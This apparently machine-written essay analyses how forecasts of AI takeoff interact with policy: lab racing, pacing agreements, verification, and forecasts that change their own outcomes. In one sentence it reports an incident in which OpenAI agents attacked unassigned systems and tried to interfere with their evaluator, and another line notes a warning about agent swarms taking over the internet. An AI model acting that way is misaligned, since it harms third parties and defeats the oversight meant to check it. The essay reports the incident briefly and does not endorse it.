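A structural model describes how each quantity depends on others, so its user can work out what a policy would do without anyone carrying it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. To find out what a low flame would do, the user replaces the equation for the flame with the value "low". In the model, the meat then comes out rare while the knob stays at high. Someone who only observed a low flame would instead infer that the knob was low.

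In Gan's model of racing labs, competition determines the research share, and a compute floor replaces that with a fixed number. The floor is introduced without a frightening incident, so the resulting delay is an effect of the policy alone.

A structural model can also produce a conditional forecast. The AI Futures Project made one when it updated on an observation, keeping only the runs of its own model that matched the speed-up it inferred from METR's report. Those runs have unusually favourable technical assumptions throughout, so they are a misleading guide to what forcing such a speed-up would achieve.

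A structural model includes only the effects written into its equations, and Gan's leave out any effect of a pause on investment in chips. The model also can't estimate how likely a government is to adopt the policy or keep to it. Human forecasters may allow for effects that no modeller included, such as a pause driving researchers abroad, but their conditional forecasts mix these effects with selection.

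A planner can reduce the mixing by asking forecasters for separate figures in the fast and calm worlds. In the example, the forecast with a slowdown is then two years longer in each world, and weighting the worlds by their present odds gives 4.5 years with a slowdown and 2.5 without. Dynomight describes a version with one market for each combination of policy and circumstance, but doesn't like it because the circumstances must include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome, and nothing that the decision itself changes. For example, sorting worlds by how capable AI was in 2030 would hide much of the effect of a slowdown imposed in 2028.

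## Who can treat the race as a choice?

A modeller can impose a slowdown by changing one number, but a real slowdown requires someone with the power to impose it. The US government could make every American lab slow down, so it can treat their racing as a choice. An engineer at one of those labs can't, so she has to predict the race instead. They should therefore use different forecasts of takeoff speed, even if they agree about the technology.

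Dario Amodei drew a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his essay of 12 September 2026. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic will give outside evaluators the same access as employees without waiting for anyone else. Limiting the pace of progress would require frontier companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from governments where necessary. Amodei also wants coordination with authoritarian governments, which he considers much harder.

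| Planner | Takes as given | Can change | Most useful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | What every lab and government does | Her own work | An average over policies, with its parts shown |
| One lab | Its rivals' racing, apart from a small response | Its own pace, and what it reveals | Race-conditional, slightly adjusted |
| All American labs | China's pace | The pace of the American frontier | One for each joint rule, with China racing |
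| The US government | China's decisions | The domestic pace, chip exports and protection against copying | One for each domestic policy, with China racing |
| The US and China together | The technology, and whether anyone cheats | The pace of the whole frontier | One for each agreement, including the chance that it fails |

### One researcher and one lab

In Gan's model of racing labs, a lab that moves one percentage point of its computing power out of capability research reaches TED-AI about three days later. Few researchers control that much computing power, so most should plan with an average over policies. They will still want the figures behind the average, because a four-year safety project is worth starting only if takeoff might be slow enough to leave time for it.

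Researchers have more influence as a group. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that appealed to a more powerful planner, the US government. According to *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), the letter urged the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing.

One lab can do more than one researcher, but not much more. Gan works out what happens if one of three racing labs cuts its research share and the other two respond in their own interests. The arrival times below are arithmetic from the formula for the length of takeoff:

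| Research share of the restrained lab | Rivals' research share | Rivals reach TED-AI after | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three labs made the same cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 18.5 months | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 18.7 months | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 20.1 months | 57% | 6% |

A lab that nearly abandons capability research delays its rivals by only two months, and its own chance of winning the prize for market leadership falls from a third to about 1%. The risk falls by 18 points, but about four fifths of the reduction in hazard comes from the restrained lab's own models and the rest from rivals slowing down. If the prize were worth less than the three labs' own stakes combined, rivals would respond to a slight slowdown by speeding up.

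A lab can pause briefly without losing much of its chance of winning the race. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. In Gan's contest, arriving two weeks after two evenly matched rivals lowers a lab's one-in-three chance of the prize by less than one percentage point. Arriving a year late halves that chance. OpenAI's pause shows that a lab can stop briefly on its own, but it is weak evidence that a lab could stop for a year.

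### Labs that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, labs choose a research share once and keep it, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up later. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh instead study two firms that can see each other's progress and change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

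In one of their examples, a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 when it develops at full speed and shrinks at a rate of 1 when its rival does. Safety advances at half of full speed. A firm that slows to the pace of safety while its rival races gives up half of its own growth, a rate of 1. If both firms slow, each also loses less to its rival, so the net cost is only 0.5. What they do depends on how these costs compare with the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh convert into a single constant rate of disaster, the effective hazard:

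| Effective hazard in the example | Each firm's best response | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Race, even if the rival would pace | Racing |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Pace if the rival will, race if it won't | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1.0 | Slow down at times, even against a rival that always races | Pacing |

In the middle row, the two firms can choose whether to race only if they act together. At an effective hazard of 0.9, pacing together is worth 16% more to each firm than racing together. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing does about 1.5% worse than if it had raced. In this model, racing is no longer stable when the danger is high enough.

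In these results, firms can keep to a slower pace without a regulator, whereas Gan concludes that labs would break a voluntary pledge on speed. Much of the difference comes from timing. In the middle row, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to race from then on, and this threat can keep both at the slower pace, but only if they start early enough. When capabilities are already far ahead of safety, the leader races permanently, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much profit and risking disaster for too long.

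Secrecy weakens the threat, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's model only when the rival deploys it, some time after building it. Mutual racing is then an equilibrium however dangerous AI is, meaning that neither firm gains by being the only one to stop. Pacing can also be an equilibrium, but at intermediate levels of danger the lag has to be short. If the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, the example's figures imply that pacing remains an equilibrium with a lag of up to 0.2 units of time at a hazard of 0.7, and up to 0.6 units at 0.9. The units don't correspond to any particular number of months.

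Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside the companies could shorten the lag. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to such evaluators, so two of the leading labs may soon be easier to observe. The benefit depends on what rivals learn from the evaluators. METR's October assessment showed that Anthropic had probably sped up, which in the model would give rivals a reason to race.

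Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's essay but added, according to Outlook India, that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would lengthen the lag and make pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a model poses no danger until its owner deploys it. This assumption is hard to reconcile with the incident Amodei cited, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked systems nobody had told them to target and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them.

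### All the American labs

The American labs could jointly adopt Gan's common rule, which would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to 69 if no foreign rival interfered. They might need legal permission to coordinate. Amodei asked for antitrust waivers, while Altman said companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting work on shared safety standards. Gan notes that American regulators judge joint standard-setting case by case, and that a rule on the pace of research is easier to defend than an agreement on prices or output. He doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. Critics such as the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives, and others argue that government intervention could protect the profits of established companies.

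On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

In Gan's model the accord doesn't slow the race, because every lab still gains as much from speeding up. Its audits could raise safety effort, but labs would offset part of the benefit. If 25% of computing power went to safety, the probability of catastrophe would be 4% under a common rule on speed and 54% under racing. Making safety research more productive would also help less than expected, because labs would race faster and lose between a quarter and a third of the gain. Turning the accord into law would make its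 safety duties binding but still let each lab choose its speed.

The auditors might do more in Fudenberg and Koh's model if they told each company how far its rivals had progressed. But the accord doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, so it doesn't guarantee that companies would learn this.

### One government and a racing rival

A government can bind all its own labs, including any that would refuse to join a voluntary rule, but not labs in another country. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adds to his model a foreign follower that is racing and starts six months behind. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, but it has less to copy as it catches up. So if the leader stopped completely, the follower would take 12 months to close the six-month gap.

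The leading country can thus pause for about a year without losing its lead. A longer or badly designed slowdown can make the world less safe:

| Policy in the leading country | Global probability of catastrophe if the follower races |
|---|---|
| No restraint | 80% |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% |
| Lag on the models used for research | 87% |
| Research share of 2.5%, the best constant share with safety at 5% | 57% |
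| Compute floors: 5% for research, 25% for safety | 41% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% |

The risk ceiling reduces the danger from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and the lag reduces it to 68%. Both fail globally because the delay comes late in takeoff. The AI Futures Project likes the risk ceiling because it puts the delay in the late stage, which is the most dangerous. But a late delay also lets the less careful follower catch up while both countries have very capable AI. A domestic regulator who ranked policies using a forecast that left out China could choose the worst one in the table.

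The common rule that suits three American labs is no safer as a national policy. If the leader kept to the rule's research share of 0.06%, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The smallest constant share that keeps the leader ahead to the end is 0.85%, which leaves a 72% probability of catastrophe because the follower is still racing close behind.

The less computing power the follower has, the less the leader needs to use for research to stay ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has ten times as much computing power as China and that this advantage is growing. A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips that uses half of them for research is using the equivalent of 5% of the leader's total. By Gan's equations, a leader with equally productive researchers could use as little as 5% of its computing power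 for research without being overtaken. The AI Futures Project's compute floors leave 5% for capabilities, so they would preserve the lead, but with no margin.

A government can also slow the follower. Halving the rate of copying, for instance through better security at the labs, would give the leader about three more months before the follower caught up. If the leader used all of that time to extend a pause, the probability of catastrophe would fall by 11 percentage points. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what chip controls might do, would add 1.3 months and cut the probability by about 5 points. Anthropic makes a related argument in a policy paper on AI leadership in 2028, saying that America and its allies should not squander their lead in computing power. The paper takes competition with China as given and treats the size of the lead as a choice.

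### The United States and China together

If both governments pause, neither needs to fear being overtaken, so they can pause for longer. A joint 12-month pause is barely safer than a pause by the leader alone, with a 27% probability of catastrophe instead of 29%. A joint 24-month pause lowers the probability to 7%, assuming that the first country to reach TED-AI also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If both takeoffs run to completion, the probability after the same pause is 79%.

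Each country would still gain by advancing in secret, and Gan works out when monitoring can prevent it. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances and the other doesn't respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. No evidence guides these numbers. A country that cheats and is caught ends up in a race. If p is the chance of catching it in time, cheating doesn't pay when

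1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32%.

"In time" means before the follower catches up with the frozen leader. At the start of the pause, catching up takes 12 months, and enough monitoring to give a 32% chance of detection reduces each country's payoff by 0.86. Cooperation is then worth 1.64, compared with 1.0 for racing. But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so a secret project started later would move faster. After 24 months, the follower could catch up in 5.7 months, and inspectors would have to look about twice as hard. Monitoring would then reduce each country's payoff by 1.80, leaving cooperation worth only 0.70, and both countries would rather race.

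The break-even point comes 18.9 months into the pause. It moves a good deal when the inputs change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement is worth keeping |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
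| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worth signing |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worth signing |

A follower with a tenth of the leader's chips would do its own research at about 32% of the leader's pace, compared with 13% in the example. By Gan's figures, the agreement would then last between 2.5 and 8 months. The pause in Plan A lasts five years, so on these numbers it would need much cheaper inspection or tight limits on new chips. If computing power stopped growing during the pause, the time available to respond wouldn't shrink.

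The result also depends on what a country gains by cheating. Gan assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In the example, though, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still reach TED-AI first. If that were all that mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

Greater danger can weaken the agreement. If governments believed that a race carried the 80% risk in Gan's simulation, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat to race would not be credible then, and the agreement would work only between months 6.1 and 10.4. High danger makes pacing easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, but their firms gain market profits gradually from a lead, whereas Gan's cheating country wins control that it values at four times its own survival.

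Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout Gan's game. Two governments that could sustain an agreement might therefore still race because each expects the other to.

### Is the race inevitable?

The economist Noah Smith argued in November 2026 on his blog, Noahpinion, that an intelligence explosion will happen if it is possible, and that people can probably do little about how it turns out. In his view, halving the pace of progress would move it from 2032 to 2037, or from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and he doesn't believe anyone could arrange one. He quotes the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Vinge thought that progress would continue even if every government feared it, because automation gives such an advantage that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets the technology first.

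The reason Vinge gives shows that no single actor can stop the race. The models' results support this, since one lab's withdrawal barely delays the others and one country's pause is safe for about a year. His conclusion that nobody can stop it, even by acting together, also requires that some capable developer will always remain outside any agreement. That may be true of cheap technologies, but frontier AI needs enormous numbers of chips, and the AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace nearly all of them. One of its members nevertheless gave even odds that a treaty would break down before 2040, so a joint halt is better described as unreliable than as impossible.

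Smith is less pessimistic than Vinge. He thinks governments could arrange a slowdown if they were frightened enough. Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months might frighten them (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

The events of 2026 support both views. Amodei's main rivals backed his call, and within 17 days of his essay six companies and the president had signed a joint document. But the document doesn't mention speed, the president opposes a slowdown, and Amodei's own company was accelerating. This is evidence that the people who could slow the race together haven't chosen to, not that they can't. A forecaster should still take it seriously when estimating how likely a slowdown is.

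The two- to five-year delay that Smith estimates also applies only until the explosion begins. Most of the pacing proposals apply after that point, when AI is already doing the research. In Gan's model, automated researchers still need chips, and people decide how many to give them. Compute floors, for instance, would lengthen the time between AC and TED-AI from 18 months to about 33, or to about 28 if safety research helps capabilities as much as the AI Futures Project assumes. Someone who thinks an explosion needs few extra chips would expect people to have much less control over this stage.

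A delay of a few years is worth having only if people can use it, and Smith disagrees with advocates of pacing most about whether they could. He expects an intelligence explosion to outpace alignment research immediately, leaving the superintelligent AI to decide its own alignment. In Gan's model, a year's delay helps because that year's safety research makes every later system less dangerous. Smith allows that pacing might work if AI improves steadily, and he leaves open whether an explosion will happen. A government that shares his uncertainty has some reason to slow AI down, even if it accepts his account of explosions.

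## How can a plan undermine the forecast it rests on?

A government that can slow its labs can also speed them up, sometimes without meaning to. Suppose officials expect a slow takeoff and relax their limits on research because there seems to be plenty of time. The labs then spend more on research and takeoff becomes fast, so relaxing the limits has made the officials' forecast wrong.

Two functions describe this loop. T(x) is the takeoff period, from an Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, when labs spend a share x of their computing power on capability research. It depends on the technology. x*(T) is the share that a plan allows when the forecast takeoff period is T, and it depends on the planner. A plan is consistent if

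T = T(x*(T))

Strategists can test a plan by working out how long takeoff would last at the research share the plan would allow, then comparing that duration with the forecast. The plan is consistent if the two match, and self-undermining if they differ by enough to remove the reason for the plan.

### A plan that flips

This example uses the arrival formula from Gan's racing model. The figures are arithmetic on an illustrative model, not predictions.

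Suppose labs spend 25% of their computing power on research, and takeoff is forecast to last 22.1 months at that share. A regulator has decided that safety researchers need at least 20 months. If the forecast is 20 months or more, she lets labs raise their research share to 50%, and if it is shorter, she holds them to 25%. She therefore allows 50%. The labs use all of it, and takeoff lasts 18 months, two months less than the safety researchers need.

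The regulator sees the new forecast and cuts the share back to 25%. Takeoff would then last 22.1 months again, so her rule would let the labs return to 50%.

| Forecast she starts from | Research share she allows | Takeoff period at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 22.1 months | 50% | 18.0 months |
| 18.0 months | 25% | 22.1 months |
| 20.0 months | 50% | 18.0 months |
| 19.9 months | 25% | 22.1 months |

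No forecast comes true under this rule. The formula assumes that labs keep the same share throughout takeoff, so the regulator would change the limit back and forth on paper or in a series of announcements before takeoff began. If the regulator kept changing the limit during takeoff, takeoff would last between 18 and 22.1 months.

Her mistake was to use the 22.1-month forecast, which applied only if labs spent 25%, to justify letting them spend 50%. With a policy-dependent forecast, she could have found the largest share that still leaves 20 months, which is about 35%. If she allows 35%, takeoff lasts 20 months, so she has no reason to change the limit.

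A plan that responds gradually to the forecast can also be consistent. Suppose she allows 35% when the forecast is 20 months, and adds or subtracts three percentage points for each month above or below that. If the forecast starts at 22.1 months, she allows 41%, which shortens takeoff to 19.1 months. Repeating the calculation gives 20.5 months, then 19.8, then 20.2, settling at about 20. Each round roughly halves the error, because an extra month in the forecast adds three points to the share, and three points shorten takeoff by about half a month. If she added more than about six points per month, each revision would overshoot by more than the last, and she wouldn't reach the consistent share by repeated revision, though it would still exist at about 35%.

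### Plans that confirm their forecasts, and warnings that don't come true

If the regulator reverses her rule, her plan makes its own forecast come true. Suppose she thinks restraint is pointless in a short takeoff, so she allows 50% when the forecast is under 20 months and holds labs to 25% when it is longer. A forecast of 18 months then produces an 18-month takeoff, and a forecast of 22.1 months produces a 22.1-month takeoff. Both plans are consistent, but in Gan's model the probability of catastrophe is 75% with the faster takeoff and about 66% with the slower one. If she starts from the 18-month forecast, it will come true, but she will have overlooked a safer plan that is just as consistent.

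People often issue warnings in the hope that they won't come true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors predicting an illness in time to prevent it. Suppose that a forecaster warns of an 18-month takeoff if labs spend 50% on research. Alarmed governments limit the labs to 10%, and takeoff lasts 28 months. Her forecast was still good, because it described what would happen if the labs spent 50%, and they never did.

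The regulator and the frightened governments both acted on a forecast and changed the outcome, but only the regulator reasoned badly. She allowed 50% because she expected plenty of time, but that justified her decision only if there would still be plenty of time after the labs moved to 50%. The governments acted because takeoff would be dangerously fast if they did nothing, and that remains true after they act.

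Forecasters can abuse this defence by claiming that people listened whenever an alarming prediction fails. Readers can check whether behaviour changed early enough and by enough to explain the result. If labs cut their share to 10% and takeoff lasted 60 months, the cut would account for only ten of the 42 extra months, and the forecaster would have to explain the other 32.

Some plans do change the length of takeoff, but by too little to matter. If the regulator had let labs go from 25% to 30%, takeoff would have lasted 21 months. Her forecast of 22.1 months would have been about a month too long, but the safety researchers would still have had their 20 months.

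### Can a public forecast stay true?

Economists asked a similar question in the 1950s, after Robert Merton's work on self-fulfilling prophecies. They wanted to know whether a published prediction can stay true if people react to it. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) studied a market in which suppliers react to price forecasts, and Herbert Simon studied election polls the same year. Both papers concluded that a correct public prediction can exist.

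Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, restates the result. Let P be the published prediction and p the value that follows. People react to the prediction, so p = R(P), where R describes their reaction. A public prediction P* is correct if R(P*) = P*. Such a prediction exists if R is bounded and continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but 2% of voters switch to the underdog for every ten points by which a poll puts her above 50%. A poll that gives her 60% will be wrong because she will then get 58%, while a poll that gives her 58.3% will be right.

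The papers use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, to show that an accurate forecast exists, but with one variable the argument is simple. Suppose that takeoff must last between 18 and 22.1 months whatever the regulator does. A forecast of 18 months can't be too high, and a forecast of 22.1 months can't be too low. If the outcome changes without jumping as the forecast rises from 18 to 22.1 months, some forecast in that range must equal its outcome. Under the regulator's original rule, the outcome jumps when the forecast reaches 20 months. A forecast just under 20 months is about two months too low, a forecast of exactly 20 is two months too high, and no forecast is right.

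Continuity is therefore harder to achieve in government policy than in a market. Thousands of suppliers with different cut-off prices together react fairly smoothly, but a regulator with one threshold produces a jump.

Even if a correct prediction exists, the forecaster may be unable to find it, because she has to know R, including how far people will believe her. In the polling example, if only half as many voters switched, the correct poll would be 59.1%, not 58.3%. Palacio-Vera considers these requirements stringent. He also describes a 1964 extension of Grunberg and Modigliani's work to farm prices, in which an imperfect public forecast keeps the price from ever reaching equilibrium.

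*Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) examines forecasts of outcomes that a policymaker will then influence. A forecaster who knows exactly how the policymaker will react to her forecast can account for the reaction and give an unbiased forecast. If she is unsure, the most accurate forecast is generally biased. Suppose, with invented figures, that takeoff would last 24 months if officials ignored the forecast, and that for each month the forecast exceeds 18, they relax limits enough to shorten takeoff by half a month. The correct forecast is then 22 months. Now suppose officials are equally likely to ignore the forecast or to react twice as strongly, shortening takeoff by a full month for each month above 18. If she forecasts 22 months, takeoff will last either 24 months or 20. To minimize her average squared error, she should forecast 21.6 months, although takeoff would then last 22.2 months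 on average. The lower forecast provokes a smaller reaction, which makes the outcome less uncertain.

In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. A takeoff forecast draws on many kinds of data, so the 1954 result does not guarantee that a correct forecast exists.

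Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into hermits, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and trackers, who do what they expect others to do. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors who join a bank run are trackers. When there are enough hermits, a forecaster who could make a correct private prediction can also make a correct public one, even without knowing how much people will believe it. When everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even if a correct private one isn't, because people make it true by acting on it.

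Labs that race only because they expect their rivals to race are trackers. The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle case behave this way, so both racing and pacing are stable there. A forecast of racing could cause a race if everyone believed it, and a forecast of pacing could likewise cause pacing.

### Forecasting rules learned under an old policy

Grunberg and Modigliani assumed that a forecaster could know how people would react. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas argued that she can't always learn this from past behaviour. Economists at the time built large models from relationships estimated on past data, such as how spending varied with income, and held those relationships fixed when simulating new policies. But people's spending, investment and pricing decisions depend on what they expect policy to be, so when policy changes, their decisions change,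 and so do the relationships in the model.

Lucas's best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and output. In his version, output rises above its trend only when prices rise faster than people expected. Suppose each unexpected percentage point of inflation adds half a point to output, and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output by one point. An economist who saw many such years might recommend 4% inflation permanently, but the gain would disappear once people expected 4%.

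Lucas's argument applies to relationships that come from people's decisions, not to those that come from technology. In Gan's model, the link between research share and takeoff length is technological, while the labs' choice of a 50% share is a decision. Suppose a government finds a way to make safety research more productive and assumes that labs will go on spending 50%:

| Productivity of safety research, relative to now | Probability of catastrophe if labs stay at 50% | Research share that racing labs choose | Takeoff period at that share | Probability of catastrophe at that share |
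|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 15.6 months | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 14.6 months | 44% |

The takeoff periods are calculated from the arrival formula, and the other figures are Gan's. Better safety research still makes the world safer in every row. But a government that planned its other policies around an 18-month takeoff would have up to three months less than it expected.

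Lucas thought economists could forecast a policy's effects if the government announced it as a clear rule and people understood it. If officials instead made a series of unexplained decisions, people would learn the new policy only gradually, and nobody could predict how they would adjust. By this argument, a published limit on research shares would be easier to plan around than case-by-case pressure on labs. But economists would still need evidence from earlier rule changes to estimate the response, and there is hardly any for limits on the pace of frontier AI.

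### Stable forecasts and accurate ones

Computer scientists have developed a more general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and so charges him more interest, which makes default more likely. Each time the bank updates its model on new data, its new predictions also change the default rates it is trying to predict.

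A forecaster might want her forecast to be performatively stable or performatively optimal. A stable forecast has the smallest possible error given the outcomes that follow from publishing it, so she has no reason to revise it afterwards. An optimal forecast has the smallest error of all the forecasts she could have published, judging each by the outcomes it would itself bring about.

One of their examples, slightly simplified, is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. With numbers chosen for illustration, the coin lands heads 70% of the time after a forecast of 50%, and two percentage points more often for every ten points the forecast rises above that. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% has a smaller average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, because the higher forecast makes the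 coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A forecaster who publishes 83% is reducing error by influencing the coin, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call steering, as opposed to learning.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updating leads to a single stable forecast if the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, it curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl) and outcomes don't react too strongly to the forecast. For a single number judged by squared error, the last condition means that moving the forecast by one month must move the actual takeoff by less than one month. The regulator's gradual rule meets this condition. If any of the three conditions fails, updating may never settle. They also show that a stable forecast can exist under weaker conditions, but updating won't necessarily reach it, as with the rule that added more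 than six points per month.

They give an example much like the regulator's first rule. The outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower, so a forecaster who keeps updating alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The optimal forecast is ½, although it is always wrong by ½. For the regulator's rule, the optimal forecast is 20 months, which is wrong by two months.

Stable and optimal forecasts are close together when the reaction is weak and the measure of error is well behaved, but "optimal" here means only "most accurate". When the regulator reversed her rule, the forecasts of 18 and 22.1 months were both stable and free of error, but one led to a more dangerous takeoff. A planner therefore needs to check that plans are consistent and then compare the consistent ones by their consequences.

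The theory suits banks and websites, which can publish a prediction, see what happens and revise it. A takeoff forecaster would have to revise the forecast before publishing it, based on a guess about how governments and labs would react.

### How often is the effect large enough to matter?

Most plans can't change takeoff enough to make the forecasts behind them wrong. In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of its computing power used for research from 25% to 26%, takeoff shortens by about a week. A university planning a safety course, for example, needn't worry that the course will make its forecast false. Even the regulator's plan failed only because of an unlucky combination of numbers. If labs move from 25% to 50%, takeoff goes from meeting a 20-month requirement to missing it only if a full-speed takeoff would last between about 16 and 20 months. A shorter takeoff would have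 missed the requirement at 25% as well, and a longer one would still meet it at 50%.

The range is much wider when a plan removes strict limits. By the same arithmetic:

| Research share before the plan | Research share after it | Full-speed takeoffs for which the plan breaks a 20-month requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 18.7 to 20 months |
| 25% | 50% | 16.1 to 20 months |
| 5% | 50% | 9.1 to 20 months |
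| 0.06% (Gan's common rule) | 50% | 1.3 to 20 months |

The third row describes a government that lifts compute floors because takeoff is slow while they are in force. Nearly all of the AI Futures Model's medians, at 9 to 18 months, fall within that range. The objection that plans have too little effect is therefore strong against small changes to the pace but weak against large ones.

A single lab can change the forecast more by speeding up than by slowing down. If one of three racing labs holds back, the other two still finish at nearly the same time as they would have otherwise. But if three labs are all spending 25% and one moves to 50%, the first TED-AI arrives after 18 months instead of 22.1. A lab that expects a slow takeoff and decides it can safely do more research may end the slow takeoff for everyone, at least until its rivals or a government respond.

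In economics, *Modest Policy Interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) defends small policy changes against Lucas's criticism. Leeper and Zha call an intervention modest if it doesn't significantly change people's beliefs about what kind of policy they are living under. Many of the changes that the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest in this sense, and an ordinary model can reliably forecast their effects. These changes can still matter economically, so a plan too small to undermine its forecast may be worth adopting.

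Their definition depends on beliefs, and the size of a change doesn't determine how people will interpret it. If a government raised the limit on research from 25% to 27%, the direct effect on takeoff would be about two weeks. But if labs took the increase as a sign that the limits would soon be lifted, they might start buying chips and hiring researchers for a race. Lucas warned against hoping that such reactions will be slow. He gave the example of a temporary income tax surcharge, which changes people's spending habits immediately.

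A single planner's effect on takeoff may also be negligible, but thousands of others may be using the same forecast. If many investors, companies and officials read that takeoff will be slow, each may spend a little more on AI or worry a little less about regulating it, and their combined effect could be large. A forecaster with that many readers has to allow for their reactions, even if no individual reader does.

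## Which real strategies rest on forecasts they would change?

OpenAI and Anthropic forecast how fast AI will advance, and their decisions help set that speed. Either company can change takeoff far more by acting on a forecast than most readers could. The AI Futures Project doesn't build frontier models, but it advises people who could slow down the companies building them.

### Altman's case for early AGI

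In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that AGI might come soon or late, and that takeoff from that point might be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds". He thought an early AGI would make a slow takeoff more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang", meaning fewer spare chips for developers to use once they had AGI. He also thought developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came early, though he didn't explain why.

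The argument supports building AGI soon, but whether that would slow takeoff depends on how developers bring the date forward. They could do so through better ideas, without adding chips. They could also buy more chips, but that would enlarge the stock that Altman wanted to keep small.

Gan's equations show how much this matters. Suppose that computing power doubles every six months, that an Automated Coder would arrive in four years, and that takeoff from AC to TED-AI would then last 18 months. A developer in a hurry reaches AC in two years instead. These figures are arithmetic on an illustrative model:

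| Doubling time of computing power if the developer hurries | Computing power at AC, compared with not hurrying | Takeoff period |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months (hurrying adds no chips) | One sixteenth | 37 months |
| 5 months | About one ninth | 29 months |
| 4 months | One quarter | 22 months |
| 3 months | The same | 13 months |

If hurrying adds no chips, Altman is right by a wide margin. Takeoff lasts twice as long, and TED-AI arrives only about five months sooner. The benefit disappears once the doubling time falls to about three and a half months, and if it falls further, hurrying makes takeoff faster.

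In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* predicted that he wouldn't get the money, but said that even 1% of it would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. A commenter quoted Mowshowitz, who wrote that the plan invalidated "the entire justification for OpenAI's strategy". In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a venture intended to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years.

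One of Altman's defenders suggested that special chips would give OpenAI a bigger lead and so more control at the decisive moment. Another commenter answered that Altman seemed to want many more chip factories around the world, which would help his competitors too. Another defender thought Altman might simply believe that faster AI is good for people alive today. That may be a reason to build chips, but relying on it means giving up the claim that OpenAI hurries in order to make takeoff slower.

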